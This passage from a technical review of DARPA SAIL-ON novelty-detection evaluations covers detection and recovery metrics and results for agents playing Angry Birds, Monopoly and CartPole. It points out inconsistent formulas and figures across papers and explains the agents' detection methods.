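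Agent A's results are odder. If its false alarms had come from random guessing at a steady rate, A would have correctly detected nearly half of the trials with novelties 1 and 16 by luck, but it detected none. This may be because A's detector was oversensitive early in a trial, when it had seen only a few levels, and became less so later.

Pinto and colleagues propose the detection rate and the delay as their two main measures, with the false alarm rate as an optional addition for evaluators who need to distinguish false alarms from misses. The random agent is a good reason to always report the false alarm rate. Holder and colleagues list all three measures, and *Program Metrics* also includes the false alarm rate.

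The score an agent can expect also depends on how many normal and changed instances a trial contains. Pinto and colleagues say that their measures don't depend on these numbers, which is true in that the formulas contain no trial lengths. But with 100 normal instances instead of 15, the same random agent would correctly detect the change in only about 12% of trials. For a trial with 15 normal and 100 changed instances, an alarm probability of 0.02 happens to be almost exactly the best choice for a random guesser.

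An agent that knew when the change could come could do even better. In Pinto and colleagues' experiment, the change always came after 10 to 20 normal levels, so an agent that first reported novelty on the 21st level would have correctly detected every trial, with no false alarms. If the switch points were evenly spread, its average delay would have been about five levels, close to B's best result. B wasn't doing this, since its delays on other novelties were much longer. But to prevent this strategy, evaluators had to keep the range of switch points secret, as well as the novelties.

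Musliner and colleagues, from the company SIFT, encountered the guessing problem in practice. They listed as a lesson in their 2021 presentation that "in a novelty-biased evaluation, false positives were beneficial to CDT", where CDT is the correctly detected trial rate. A false alarm disqualifies a trial, but a detector prone to false alarms can still raise CDT because it fires for reasons unrelated to the novelty. When most instances are changed, most of its reports happen to come at the right time.

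Musliner and colleagues removed a detector they called semi-random from their own Angry Birds agent. The agent's correct detection rate fell, which they labelled bad, and so did its false alarm rate, which they labelled good. Those labels fit the scores, but the lost detections may not have been worth much. If the detector was firing more or less at random, the lower detection rate was a more accurate measure of what the agent could detect.

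Evaluators can easily guard against this by including trials in which nothing changes. Musliner and colleagues mention that only some of the program's trials included novelty. In an unchanged trial of 115 instances, the random agent would raise a false alarm about 90% of the time, so even a few such trials would expose it.

Pinto and colleagues considered plotting detection delay against the false alarm rate at many thresholds. Researchers who monitor data streams for unusual events use a similar plot, called an activity monitoring operating characteristic curve. Pinto's team decided against it because they wanted to know whether a trial contained any false alarms, not how often they occurred. Their reasoning suits a trial with a single change, but a deployed system may process thousands of normal instances before anything changes, and its operators would need to know how often to expect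 false alarms.

### Measuring recovery

For recovery, evaluators need some measure of how well the agent does the task, such as games won, points scored or images named correctly. Holder and colleagues then compare the agent with the baseline agent in two ways:

reaction performance = (agent after the change) ÷ (baseline before the change)

share of post-novelty performance = (agent after) ÷ (agent after + baseline after)

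Suppose the baseline wins 60% of games before the change and 20% after it, while the agent wins 45% after it. The agent's reaction performance is 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75. Its share of post-novelty performance is 45 ÷ (45 + 20), or 0.69.

A reaction performance of 1 means that the agent does as well on the changed task as the baseline did on the normal one. By this standard, the agent in the example hasn't fully recovered. But no agent could reach 1 if the change made winning much harder for everybody, so the share, which the program called "performance task improvement", compares both agents on the changed task. A share of 0.5 means that they do equally well. At 0.69, the agent did much better than the baseline, which can't handle novelty.

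Pinto and colleagues sort novelties by the best performance any agent could achieve after the change. The best possible performance is below the baseline's normal level after a *hazard*, above it after a *bonus*, and about the same after a *neutral* novelty. Reaction performance therefore tends to be high for a bonus and low for a hazard, however well the agent adapts.

The program also measured recovery at different times. Holder and colleagues list reaction performance for all the changed instances and for the first 10% of them, and they list the share for both of those periods and for the last 10%. Comparing the shares for the first and last 10% gives some idea of whether the agent gained on the baseline as it saw more of the novelty. *Program Metrics* also distinguishes tests in which the agent has to detect the change itself from tests in which it is told. An agent that recovers only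 when told is held back by its detection, while one that fails to recover in both has trouble adapting.

Neither formula includes the agent's own performance before the change. The agent in the example above, which wins 45% of games after the change, would score 0.75 and 0.69 whether the novelty had halved its win rate from 90% or had no effect on it. Holder and colleagues say the agent should do at least as well as the baseline before the change, but an agent that starts out much better can lose a lot of its ability and still score well. An agent can also score well through resilience, meaning that its method never relied on what changed.

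The share can also mislead when the baseline rarely wins after the change. If the baseline wins no games, an agent that wins a single game gets a share of 1, the maximum. An agent that wins 4.5% against the baseline's 2% gets the same 0.69 as the agent that wins 45% against 20%. Reading the share together with reaction performance avoids this problem, since the weaker agent's reaction performance would be only 0.075.

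### Different formulas under the same name

Pinto and colleagues and Holder and colleagues both use the name "novelty reaction performance", abbreviated NRP, but they calculate it differently. The 2025 overview uses the plain ratio given above. The 2022 paper uses a share instead:

reaction performance (2022) = (agent after) ÷ (baseline before + agent after)

For the agent in the example, the 2022 formula gives 45 ÷ (60 + 45), or 0.43, while the 2025 formula gives 0.75. An agent that fully recovers to the baseline's normal level scores 0.5 under the 2022 formula and 1 under the 2025 formula. Someone who mistook a 2022 score of 0.5 for a 2025 score would conclude that a fully recovered agent had lost half its performance.

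*Program Metrics* also uses the plain ratio, so the 2022 paper's method wasn't replaced everywhere. But *Program Metrics* applies the ratio only to the last 100 samples of a test, whereas Holder and colleagues' overall score covers everything after the change. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Welcome to Sail-On Client’s documentation!* says the software is intended for vision-based agents, so the game environments may not have followed every detail.

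The late-trial version of the share has a similar problem. Holder and colleagues define it as a share, but *Program Metrics* gives a formula that divides the agent's performance by the baseline's. If the percentages in the example came from the end of a trial, the agent would score 45 ÷ (45 + 20), or 0.69, under the first definition and 45 ÷ 20, or 2.25, under the second.

For a single trial, a reaction performance ratio of r converts to a 2022 score of r ÷ (1 + r). The conversion isn't exact for averages. If an agent has ratios of 0.5 and 1.5 in two trials, the average is 1, which suggests full recovery. The matching 2022 scores are 0.33 and 0.6, and their average of 0.47 converts back to a ratio of only 0.88. Published scores are usually averages over many trials, so readers can't compare them across papers without checking the formula, and even then the comparison is only approximate.

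### Recovery in the Angry Birds experiment

Pinto and colleagues measured performance by game score. No Angry Birds program was clearly the best, so they used the average of three programs from an annual Angry Birds competition as the baseline. They reported three recovery scores, all of them shares. The first is the 2022 version of reaction performance. The second is the agent's share of post-novelty performance over the last ten levels. The third, which can be called the improvement score, compares the agent with itself:

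improvement score = (agent in last ten changed levels) ÷ (agent in first ten + agent in last ten)

An improvement score above 0.5 means that the agent got better as the changed levels went on. The paper gives results for eight pairings of agent and novelty:

| Novelty | Kind | Agent | Reaction performance (2022) | Late share | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neutral | B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
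| 2 | Bonus | A | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Bonus | B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Bonus | A | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 14 | Bonus | B | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 15 | Hazard | A | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 15 | Hazard | B | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 18 | Neutral | B | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Reaction performance can overstate or understate how well an agent handled a novelty. Novelty 2 made the game easier, so A ended up slightly behind the baseline even though its reaction performance was 0.52, which would normally suggest slightly more than a full recovery. On novelty 15, B's reaction performance was only 0.12, which corresponds to roughly 14% of the baseline's normal score. But the novelty was so damaging that B was still scoring nearly three times as much as the baseline by the end.

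Pinto and colleagues conclude from the late share of 0.74 that B had adapted to novelty 15. On novelty 18, B beat the baseline without improving over time, so they suggest that it adapted as soon as the change came. Resilience would explain both results equally well. B may have played in a way that these changes affected less, or it may have been a better player to begin with.

B took an average of 4.3 levels to detect novelty 14. If it had played at the baseline's level until then and adapted immediately afterwards, its first ten levels would have been noticeably worse than its last ten, and its improvement score would have been roughly 0.55. Its actual score was 0.49, which suggests that B had its advantage from the start of the novelty, before it had usually detected anything. The only clear sign of improvement in the table is Agent A's statistically significant 0.53 on novelty 4, and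 that improvement only brought A level with the baseline.

Detecting a change didn't guarantee recovery either. Agent A correctly detected novelty 15 in 84% of trials, after about nine levels on average, and then scored nothing for the rest of the trial. Agent B detected novelty 1 in 60% of trials and finished no better than the baseline. Holder and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the whole program, writing that reaction performance "does not directly depend on accurate novelty detection".

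## Detecting changed rules in Monopoly

Two groups of designers, one at Georgia Tech and the other at Arizona State and Tufts, have published descriptions of their Monopoly agents together with the scores from USC's evaluations. These descriptions help explain the scores, whereas nobody can trace the scores of the anonymous Angry Birds agents back to how those agents worked. Monopoly's rules are also exact, so it is possible to follow what happens inside an agent when a rule changes.

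### The GNOME simulator

USC's simulator, GNOME (Generating Novelty in Open-world Multi-agent Environments), runs the full four-player game. Players can own 28 of the board's 40 squares, and they win by bankrupting everyone else. *Decision Making in Monopoly using a Hybrid Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (Bonjour, Haliem and colleagues, 2021) lists 2,922 possible actions, of which 2,268 are offers to swap one property for another. A player can make these offers even between other players' turns, but can buy a property from the bank only after landing on it. An agent therefore gets far more chances to learn about some rules than about others.

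To change a rule, the evaluators replace one of the simulator's functions with another that accepts similar inputs. For example, they can replace the function that pays players $200 for passing Go with one that charges a wealth tax. In the World Economic Forum's *How Monopoly is helping create the AI of the future* (2021), one of GNOME's developers explains that a person might respond to this change by keeping cash in hand when approaching Go, while an AI player focused on buying property may not find the right balance until it is too late.

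Kejriwal and Thomas also demonstrated a board with each of the two tax squares expanded into five consecutive squares, so a player could pay the tax several times on one lap. In another novelty, every property had the same colour except for one small group. Players could then rarely complete a set, and everyone kept collecting $200 a lap, so the games tended never to end.

A new rule also applies to the three opponents, which don't adapt, so it can raise the tested agent's win rate by hurting them more. *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer, 2023) measured how much rule changes alone can affect results. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent that won 69% of normal games played 10,000 games at a time under new rules. Paying every player $1,000 for passing Go cut its win rate by about a fifth, to roughly 55%, perhaps because richer opponents are harder to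 bankrupt. Charging every player $500 instead raised its win rate by about a twentieth. When owners could collect rent only while they were in jail, the agent won almost no games. Players rarely go bankrupt without rent, so many of those games may have had no winner.

### Working out a rule from a wrong prediction

The Arizona State and Tufts group detects novelty by predicting the board and checking the prediction. Thai, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments*, describe the procedure. The agent stores the normal rules as a list of actions, the conditions each action requires and the effects it has. Between one of its moves and the next, the simulator sends it the other players' actions and the resulting board. The agent applies the rules it knows to those actions and compares the board it expected with the board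 it received. Any of the following counts as a sign of novelty:

- Something changes although nobody took an action that would change it.
- A player takes an action that isn't on the list.
- An action fails even though the player met all its conditions.
- An action succeeds even though the player didn't meet one of them.
- An action has an effect other than the listed one.

Suppose a player with $500 pays the normal fine of $50 to leave jail. The agent makes a prediction and then sees the actual amount:

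expected cash = 500 − 50 = 450

observed cash = 477

The $27 discrepancy is enough to report a novelty. To find out what has changed, the agent uses answer set programming, a type of logic programming in which the programmer writes down facts and rules and a solver finds every combination of facts that satisfies them. The agent deletes the fact that the fine is 50 and lets the solver try every whole number from 1 to 500. It also adds a constraint, that the predicted cash must equal the observed cash:

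500 − fine = 477

Only a fine of 23 satisfies it. Since only one candidate is left and it differs from the old value of 50, the agent changes the fine to 23 in its rules and uses it in its next predictions.

The solver can find the right number only if the agent is solving for the right rule. If the fine were still $50 but the bank now gave released prisoners a $27 refund, the player would also end up with $477, and the solver would again return $23 as the fine. That mistake would be harmless as long as the refund always came with the fine.

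*An Architecture for Novelty Handling in a Multi-Agent Stochastic Environment* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group, describes a separate component for each kind of change, such as a new jail fine or a new charge for paying off a mortgage. The agent could detect a change that nobody on the team had anticipated, because any wrong prediction would reveal it, but it could use these components to characterise a change only if somebody had thought of that parameter. The paper also acknowledges that the agent might not be able to tell which of several simultaneous changes had caused a discrepancy. *Coltrane*'s developers report that their system, which searches for edits to a program of the rules, characterises changes accurately without anyone having to anticipate them.

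Exact prediction also explains why these agents raise so few false alarms. A $50 fine always costs $50, so when the rules are normal and the agent has stored them correctly, it never sees a discrepancy. Dice are different. In *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, the Arizona State and Tufts designers describe how their 2021 agent estimated the probability of each face from the rolls it saw, starting from a prior belief. For a six-sided die, the estimate has this form:

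estimated chance of a face = (times rolled + a) ÷ (all rolls + 6a)

Here a is the number of imaginary rolls the agent adds for each face so that it doesn't overreact to a few real ones. If a is 10 and the agent sees 20 sixes in 60 rolls, it estimates the chance of a six as (20 + 10) ÷ (60 + 60), or 25%, although sixes made up a third of the actual rolls. The agent doesn't need this adjustment to detect an extra die or an extra side, since a single roll can reveal either.

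### Georgia Tech's agent: no false alarms, a quarter missed

Peng, Balloch and Riedl (2021), in *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games*, used a similar method but stored the rules differently. Their agent keeps a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which one link might record that rolling a five on Baltic Avenue leads to Vermont Avenue. It learns these links by playing normal games. If a link later disappears or a new one appears between facts that shouldn't change, the agent reports a novelty.

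Peng and colleagues' agent detected 73.8% of the novelties in a hidden-novelty test by the USC team and raised no false alarms. Peng's team knew only that any rule or attribute of the board might change. They don't report the number of novelties, so it is hard to say how precise the 73.8% is.

The reported average detection time of 5.86 steps makes the agent look slower than it was. When the agent detected a novelty, it did so in a single step. The average is higher only because it includes the length of the games in which the agent detected nothing. Each missed novelty must have added about 20 steps to produce that average. The agent recognised a change either as soon as it saw the evidence or never, as one would expect from a method that looks for broken links. Its win rate didn't always fall when it missed a novelty, so some of the missed changes may not have called for a different strategy.

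The hidden test covered only detection. Peng and colleagues tested adaptation themselves by raising the price of some properties to $1,499 or cutting their rent to zero. Their agent's win rate against a rule-based opponent fell from about 48% to about 25%, then returned to around 50% with retraining. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent also recovered, but more slowly. However, both agents retrained offline, which SAIL-ON's rules didn't allow during a trial. The designers planned to have their agent practise between moves in imaginary games, using the rules it had learned, but had so far tested only how well those rules predicted the next state.

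### How the 2021 Arizona State and Tufts agent chose its moves

The 2021 agent looked only one move ahead. Its designers considered simulating whole games but decided that there were too many possible dice rolls, cards, trades and bids, especially as USC limited each game to three hours. They also ruled out training a large neural network to judge positions, because they didn't know which version of the game it would have to judge. Instead, the agent imagined each available move and scored the resulting position with a formula:

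value = assets + short-term rent + long-term rent + monopoly value

*Assets* is the value of the agent's unmortgaged properties. *Short-term rent* is the rent it expects to receive over the next five turns, minus the rent it expects to pay, given each player's chance of landing on each property. *Long-term rent* is a similar figure for five laps of the board, assuming players are equally likely to land on any property.

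*Monopoly value* estimates what the agent could gain by completing a set. The agent first works out how much money it should have after five laps:

future funds = cash + 5 × (payment for passing Go) + long-term rent

For each colour in which the agent owns a property, it calculates the rent it could charge if it spent all these funds on buying the rest of the set and building there. It halves that figure for each property it still lacks, so it counts half of the potential rent if it owns two properties out of three, and a quarter if it owns one. The monopoly value is the highest of the resulting figures. Before comparing moves, the agent discards any that would leave it with too little cash to cover an unlucky card or the highest rent it might have to pay next.

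When the agent detects a changed rule, it updates the numbers in this formula. For example, if players lose $500 for passing Go instead of gaining $200, the agent expects to pay $2,500 over five laps rather than receive $1,000. Its future funds drop by $3,500, so completing a set looks less attractive. If the number of dice changes, the agent recalculates the chance of landing on each property, and the rents in the formula change accordingly. The agent doesn't need retraining because its strategy is the formula, which takes its numbers from the current game.

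### What the 2021 agent detected and how often it won

The hidden-novelty test used trials of 100 games against three baseline agents. The table gives the agent's win rate and the share of trials in which it correctly detected the novelty, next to the best competing agent's result on each measure.

| Novelty | Difficulty | Detected | Best competitor | Win rate | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
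| None | – | – | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| Class | Easy | 40.0% | 20.0% | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| Class | Medium | 46.7% | 20.0% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| Class | Hard | 48.0% | 24.0% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| Attribute | Easy | 90.3% | 80.0% | 70.5% | 62.3% |
| Attribute | Medium | 90.0% | 90.0% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
| Attribute | Hard | 75.0% | 20.0% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Representation | Easy | 52.0% | 3.3% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
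| Representation | Medium | 32.0% | 13.3% | 78.1% | 50.9% |
| Representation | Hard | 32.0% | 20.0% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

The agent was best at detecting attribute changes, such as new rents or mortgage rates. This fits its design, since it compared current values with a list of expected ones. The difficulty grades did not predict the results well. The agent detected hard class changes slightly more often than easy ones, and won more games with hard representation changes than with easy ones.

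The detection figures are less certain than the win rates because the 2022 paper by Thai and colleagues gives lower ones for what appears to be the same evaluation. Its average win rates for the three types match this table to two decimal places. But its detection rates are 31% for class changes, 72% for attribute changes and 23% for representation changes, while the table's averages are 45%, 85% and 39%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It reports that the evaluation had 500 trials and more than 50 novelties.

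In the same paper, the designers report a correct detection rate of 100% on changes they had invented themselves, with at least five changes of each of four kinds. On the evaluators' hidden changes, the rate was between 23% and 72%. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because the designers grouped all ten runs of a novelty into one trial, so the agent apparently needed to detect it only once in ten attempts. Scoring is unlikely to explain the whole gap, and the rest probably reflects the usual advantage of testing an agent on one's own novelties.

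#### Winning without detecting the change

With hard representation changes, the agent correctly detected the novelty in only 32% of trials, yet it won 81.6% of games, compared with 76.5% before any novelty. Even if it won every game in the trials where it detected the change, it must have won at least about 73% in the others, assuming each trial counts equally. So without correctly detecting the change, it won almost as often as it did in the normal game.

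Representation changes moved properties around the board or altered the colour sets they belonged to. The simulator includes some of this information in the current state it gives an agent, so the agent may have put the new layout into its formula and adapted well without recognising or reporting the change. The low detection rate may also include trials disqualified by a false alarm, but the designers give no separate false alarm rate for this evaluation.

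The change may also have made winning easier. The best competitor's win rate rose from 63.6% to 67.7%, although its detection rate was at most 20%. An unfamiliar board probably hurts opponents with fixed strategies, which can help any tested agent that reads the new layout. The small increase over 76.5% is therefore weak evidence of adaptation, but the result does show that this agent rarely needed to report a layout change to cope with it.

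#### Detecting the change and losing anyway

Hard class changes produced the opposite pattern. The Arizona State and Tufts agent detected 48% of them, twice the best competitor's rate, but it won only 28.9% of its games, while the competitor won 43.2%. This was the only setting in which another team's agent won more often. The Arizona State and Tufts agent's win rate fell almost 48 percentage points from its normal level, while the competitor's fell about 20, if it was the same agent as in the top row.

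The designers don't explain the loss, but their formula may be the reason. It can handle a changed rent or a larger colour set by taking a new number, but a class novelty can add a new kind of property or action. If none of the four terms measures how that addition affects the game, the agent may detect the change and still value every position by the old standards. A simpler player could do better in such a game because it relies less on those standards.

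### The 2023 agent and its short simulations

The group's later agent uses short simulations instead of a single look ahead. It plays out each possible action several times in its own copy of the game, stopping after a fixed number of moves or when the game ends. It then chooses the action with the highest average result.

A short simulation usually ends long before the game does, so the agent also has to estimate the value of the position where the simulation stops. It adds up the value of its assets and its prospects of a monopoly, as before. It also runs a second simulation in a simplified version of Monopoly in which, for example, it cannot buy or trade. This gives a rough idea of the longer term with much less computation.

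The agent now applies a detected change both to its copy of the game and to the values used in the estimate at the end of a simulation. If the jail fine is $23, for example, the copy deducts $23 whenever a simulated player pays it. If the agent discovers a new action, it adds the action and its effects to the copy so that it can simulate the action before using it in the real game. Thai and colleagues kept the simulations short partly to save time and partly to limit the harm from a wrongly characterised novelty. If the agent has misunderstood a rule, the error is small when it looks a few moves ahead but can grow if it plans a whole game.

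### Near-perfect detection

USC tested this agent on more than 60 hidden novelties in at least 600 trials of 100 games each. The evaluators, for their part, knew nothing about the agent's design. The novelties were of three types. An action novelty might let players stay in jail voluntarily for a fee, an interaction novelty might let them lend each other money, and a relation novelty might force them to build evenly across a colour set. (These are the designers' own illustrations.)

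Thai and colleagues report the agent's win rate as a ratio to the baseline agent's win rate of 65%. The table shows these ratios converted back to win rates.

| Novelty | Difficulty | Detected | False alarms | Wins before | Wins after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Easy | 100% | 0% | 92.0% | 98.7% |
| Action | Medium | 100% | 0% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Action | Hard | 100% | 0% | 89.0% | 93.0% |
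| Interaction | Easy | 100% | 0% | 80.8% | 84.8% |
| Interaction | Medium | 100% | 0% | 92.8% | 87.2% |
| Interaction | Hard | 100% | 0% | 79.2% | 73.6% |
| Relation | Easy | 100% | 0% | 95.6% | 95.2% |
| Relation | Medium | 100% | 0% | 86.0% | 79.2% |
| Relation | Hard | 80% | 0% | 97.6% | 94.4% |

This detection record is much better than the one from 2021, but the improvement can't all be credited to the agent because the two evaluations used different types of novelty. Some of the new types may have been easier to notice. For example, a loan request or a new way to stay in jail appears in the list of actions as one the agent has never seen, which takes little reasoning to spot.

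The win rates are weak evidence of recovery. The agent was playing ordinary Monopoly before the novelty in every row, yet its win rate ranged from 79.2% to 97.6%. That 18-point spread must come from chance or from differences between trials that the paper doesn't describe, and it is more than twice the largest change after a novelty, which was less than seven points. It's safe to conclude that the agent remained much stronger than the baseline's normal level, but not that it gained from action novelties or lost from relation ones.

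#### What access to the simulator may have contributed

The agent that USC scored differed somewhat from the one described above. Answer set programming had worked very well in the designers' own tests, but it could be slow, and a game of Monopoly can go on indefinitely. For the hidden-novelty test, Thai and colleagues therefore relied on ordinary Python code and what they call "the access to the simulator" instead of first modelling the game in the solver. The scores support the idea of comparing expectations with observations, but they don't show that the logic solver could have achieved the same result in time.

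The designers don't say exactly what this access involved. The most charitable reading is that the agent used the simulator's code for *normal* Monopoly to calculate what should happen next. Even this would be a big advantage, because the agent would have an essentially perfect model of the old rules, including any quirks in USC's software. Every discrepancy would then be real, so we would expect a false alarm rate of zero. A robot or a vehicle has no equivalent, because nobody can give it code that exactly predicts how the world normally behaves.

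Access could also have meant that the agent could inspect parts of the *changed* game that a player wouldn't see, which would come close to the technical side effects that USC asked teams not to exploit. The misses on hard relation changes count against at least the strongest form of this explanation, because an agent that could read the new rules wouldn't have had to wait for somebody to trigger them.

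#### Changes that only a rare action reveals

Thai and colleagues attribute the missed 20% to the agent sometimes never taking the actions that would reveal the change. In their example, a player who builds on one property of a set must build on the others in the same move, or the simulator cancels the building when the move ends. If the rule applies only to the green properties, the agent has to own all of them and then build unevenly before it sees anything unusual. Green is among the most expensive sets, and the agent might never complete it during a trial.

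If the agent takes an action in just 2% of games, it has an 84% chance of taking it at least once in 90 games with the changed rule, but only an 18% chance in ten. Trials of 100 games therefore gave the agent many chances to encounter a new rule, and its detection rate would probably have been lower in shorter trials.

A good player may also never take the action that would reveal a rule change, because that action is usually a bad move. The group's 2022 paper gives the example of selling a hotel. An agent that has built one is usually winning and has no reason to sell, so it never learns that the sale price has changed. Thai and colleagues acknowledge that their agent doesn't look for novelties. They suggest having it try actions it hasn't taken before, though it would lose some games in the short term as a result. None of their agents did this in these evaluations.

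### The same agent without its novelty handler

Thai and colleagues, who designed the 2023 agent, tested it with and without the part that detects, characterises and adapts to changes, to separate adaptation from plain good play.

| Novelty | Win rate with handler | Win rate without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 83.2% | 76.4% | 6.8 points |
| Relation | 81.9% | 68.5% | 13.4 points |
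| Interaction | 89.6% | 72.5% | 17.1 points |

The handler helped with all three types. The evidence is weakest for action novelties, where the standard deviations of 5 to 6 points are nearly as large as the improvement, and the designers don't report how many trials they ran. The benefit also depended on the specific change. A ban on building in one colour can ruin a strategy for buying and trading, while a new price for selling houses hardly matters to an agent that rarely sells them.

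An earlier comparison in the 2022 paper showed similar differences, from about 7 points for most kinds of change to 14 for changes to an action's conditions, such as the building ban. The agent without the handler won 68% to 73% of those games, not far below the 76.5% the group reports for normal Monopoly. Thai and colleagues concluded at the time that there wasn't much difference between the two versions of the agent.

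Most of the 2023 agent's success therefore came from being good at Monopoly. Even with no means of handling novelty, it won more often than the baseline did in the normal game (65%). It was also much stronger than the best learning agent from Bonjour and colleagues, which had won 91% of its games against fixed-strategy opponents. When the designers ran games between two copies of the 2023 agent, the learning agent and a fixed-strategy player, each copy won about 43% of games and the learning agent won 12%.

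## Noticing changed dynamics in CartPole and VizDoom

For the Monopoly agents, an unexpected $27 in a player's account was proof that a rule had changed. Agents in CartPole and VizDoom rarely get such proof because their predictions are usually slightly wrong anyway, as balls knock the cart about and enemies move while the agent is deciding what to do. The agent has to judge whether an error is larger than usual, or whether small errors have become more common. Reporting novelty too readily will cause false alarms after a run of bad luck, but waiting for stronger evidence may mean reporting the change late or missing it.

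### Ordinary variation in the two environments

The moving objects in WSU's 3D CartPole are balls that fly around a walled arena. Each ball adds six numbers to the agent's input, whose range of 37 to 73 numbers therefore allows for up to six balls. A ball that hits the cart will probably disturb the pole, and even a competent agent sometimes fails when nothing has changed. WSU's baseline agent, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, kept the pole up for an average of 160 of the 200 steps in normal episodes. (An episode is one attempt at balancing the pole, and counts as one instance.)

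According to Boult and colleagues, WSU's published CartPole simulation has roughly 200 changeable properties, some with simple settings and others deep in the physics code. An evaluator could change the number, size or stickiness of the balls, make them chase the cart instead of moving at random, or make them coordinate. Some changes might help, since a sticky ball could steady the pole.

In VizDoom, the agent can step in four directions, turn 45 degrees either way, shoot, or do nothing. The map contains enemies, health packs, ammunition and traps. Bercasio and colleagues, who also measured the effects of new Monopoly rules, added six novelties to WSU's VizDoom software. In one, the player loses a health point every seven turns. Health also falls in the normal game, so an agent would have to notice losses that no enemy or trap caused. In another, the player turns another 15 degrees left after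 every rotation. An agent that knows its own heading could notice this immediately, because a normal rotation is always 45 degrees.

### How the WOW-agent predicts the next state

The Weibull-Open-World agent, or WOW-agent, came from the group at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs. Before each push, it loads the current state into its own copy of the simulator to predict what each available action would do. It picks the action with the best score, which rewards an upright pole and penalises being close to a possible collision. It normally looks one step ahead, but looks two ahead when a collision is likely or when it detects a likely change in the world.

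The agent also uses these predictions to look for novelty, by comparing the state it predicted with the one it observes after acting. The two can match almost perfectly in ordinary two-dimensional CartPole, but not in WSU's version, partly because the agent receives truncated positions and velocities. It also can't reconstruct the simulator's exact state, because the simulator stores the cart's position as a base plus an offset but reports the centre of mass, and infinitely many combinations of base and offset give the same centre of mass.

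Of the 64 measurements the agent tracks, 21 are prediction errors, 34 describe where objects start, and nine describe how fast they move. The position and speed measurements can reveal some novelties without any prediction, such as a ball so small that it gets closer to the wall than any ball did in training.

### From unusual measurements to an alarm

The designers ran the agent 3,000 times in the unchanged world to learn how large each measurement normally gets. They used only the first 40 steps of each run, which kept most collisions out of the data. They then fitted a Weibull distribution to the 100 most extreme values of each measurement.

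The Weibull distribution comes from extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate how high a river will rise in a once-a-century flood. Just as the average of many random values tends towards a bell curve, whatever distribution the values came from, the largest tends towards one of three families of curves. The Weibull family applies when the values have a limit. The designers could therefore model rare errors without assuming much about ordinary ones. Some measurements, such as speed, have no obvious limit, but the designers used the Weibull for all 64 for simplicity.

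The fitted curve turns a measurement x into a probability of novelty:

P(x) = 1 − exp(−((x − μ) ÷ σ)^ξ), for x above μ

Here μ sets where the curve begins, σ how far it spreads, and ξ its shape. For example, if μ is 0, σ is 1 and ξ is 2, an error of 0.5 gives a probability of 22%, an error of 1 gives 63%, and an error of 2.15 gives 99%.

At every step, the agent adds up the probabilities from all its measurements. A high total at one step is poor evidence of novelty because the agent checks so many measurements. On a bell curve, a value falls more than three standard deviations from the mean about 0.27% of the time. With 64 measurements and 40 steps, that would produce about seven such outliers per normal episode.

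The agent therefore compares whole episodes. It calculates the mean and standard deviation of the totals from the first 40 steps, μₜ and σₜ, and compares them with the values for normal episodes, μₙ and σₙ. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

D = ln(σₙ ÷ σₜ) + (σₜ² + (μₜ − μₙ)²) ÷ (2σₙ²) − ½

D is zero when the distributions match. If the spread stays the same and the mean rises by one normal standard deviation, D is 0.5. If the mean rises by three, D is 4.5, so a large shift counts for much more than several small ones.

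Finally, the agent estimates how unusual that divergence would be in the normal world and accumulates the result over successive episodes. Smoothing keeps an occasional collision from having much effect, while evidence of a subtle change can build up over time. The designers set the threshold for accumulated probability at 0.99. Episodes that end before step 40 supply too little data for a reliable comparison, so the designers added a rule, which they call ad hoc, that raises the estimate after several consecutive failures.

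### What the WOW-agent detected

WSU ran a hidden-novelty test with four types of change at three levels of difficulty, and 30 trials for each combination. Each trial had 200 episodes, and the first 20 to 40 were normal. The agent raised no false alarms in these 360 trials, so it probably raises them in fewer than 1% of trials. The last two columns below give the average share of an episode's 200 steps for which each agent balanced the pole after the change.

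| Type | Difficulty | Detected | Delay (episodes) | WOW-agent | Baseline agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Easy | 100% | 3.8 | 83% | 67% |
| Agents | Medium | 100% | 3.7 | 75% | 60% |
| Agents | Hard | 100% | 3.8 | 64% | 53% |
| Actions | Easy | 100% | 15.3 | 63% | 60% |
| Actions | Medium | 100% | 6.4 | 44% | 47% |
| Actions | Hard | 100% | 4.0 | 32% | 37% |
| Relations | Easy | 0% | – | 89% | 75% |
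| Relations | Medium | 0% | – | 88% | 72% |
| Relations | Hard | 10% | 74 | 85% | 70% |
| Interactions | Easy | 0% | – | 89% | 79% |
| Interactions | Medium | 3% | 153 | 90% | 78% |
| Interactions | Hard | 0% | – | 90% | 78% |

The delays of 74 and 153 episodes are corrected figures. Boult and colleagues give averages of 7.43 and 5.10, but they appear to have counted every missed trial as a delay of zero. The agent detected a medium interaction change in only one trial, so the average should be that trial's delay, which must be a whole number. Multiplying 5.10 by the 30 trials gives 153. The same correction for the three hard relation changes the agent detected gives an average of about 74.

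These four late reports may not be real detections. The agent went through roughly 30,000 changed episodes of these two types. If it raised only four mistaken alarms in that many episodes, it could easily have raised none in the roughly 11,000 normal episodes of the whole test.

In these trials, the "agents" were the balls and their "actions" were how they moved. The WOW-agent detected every action change, including balls that aimed at the cart. But it could not move fast enough to dodge those balls, and at the hard level it kept the pole up only 32% of the time, slightly less than the baseline. Its designers suggest giving more weight to avoiding collisions so that it would move away earlier, but they had not built this in. A stronger push might also have helped, but the environment didn't allow it.

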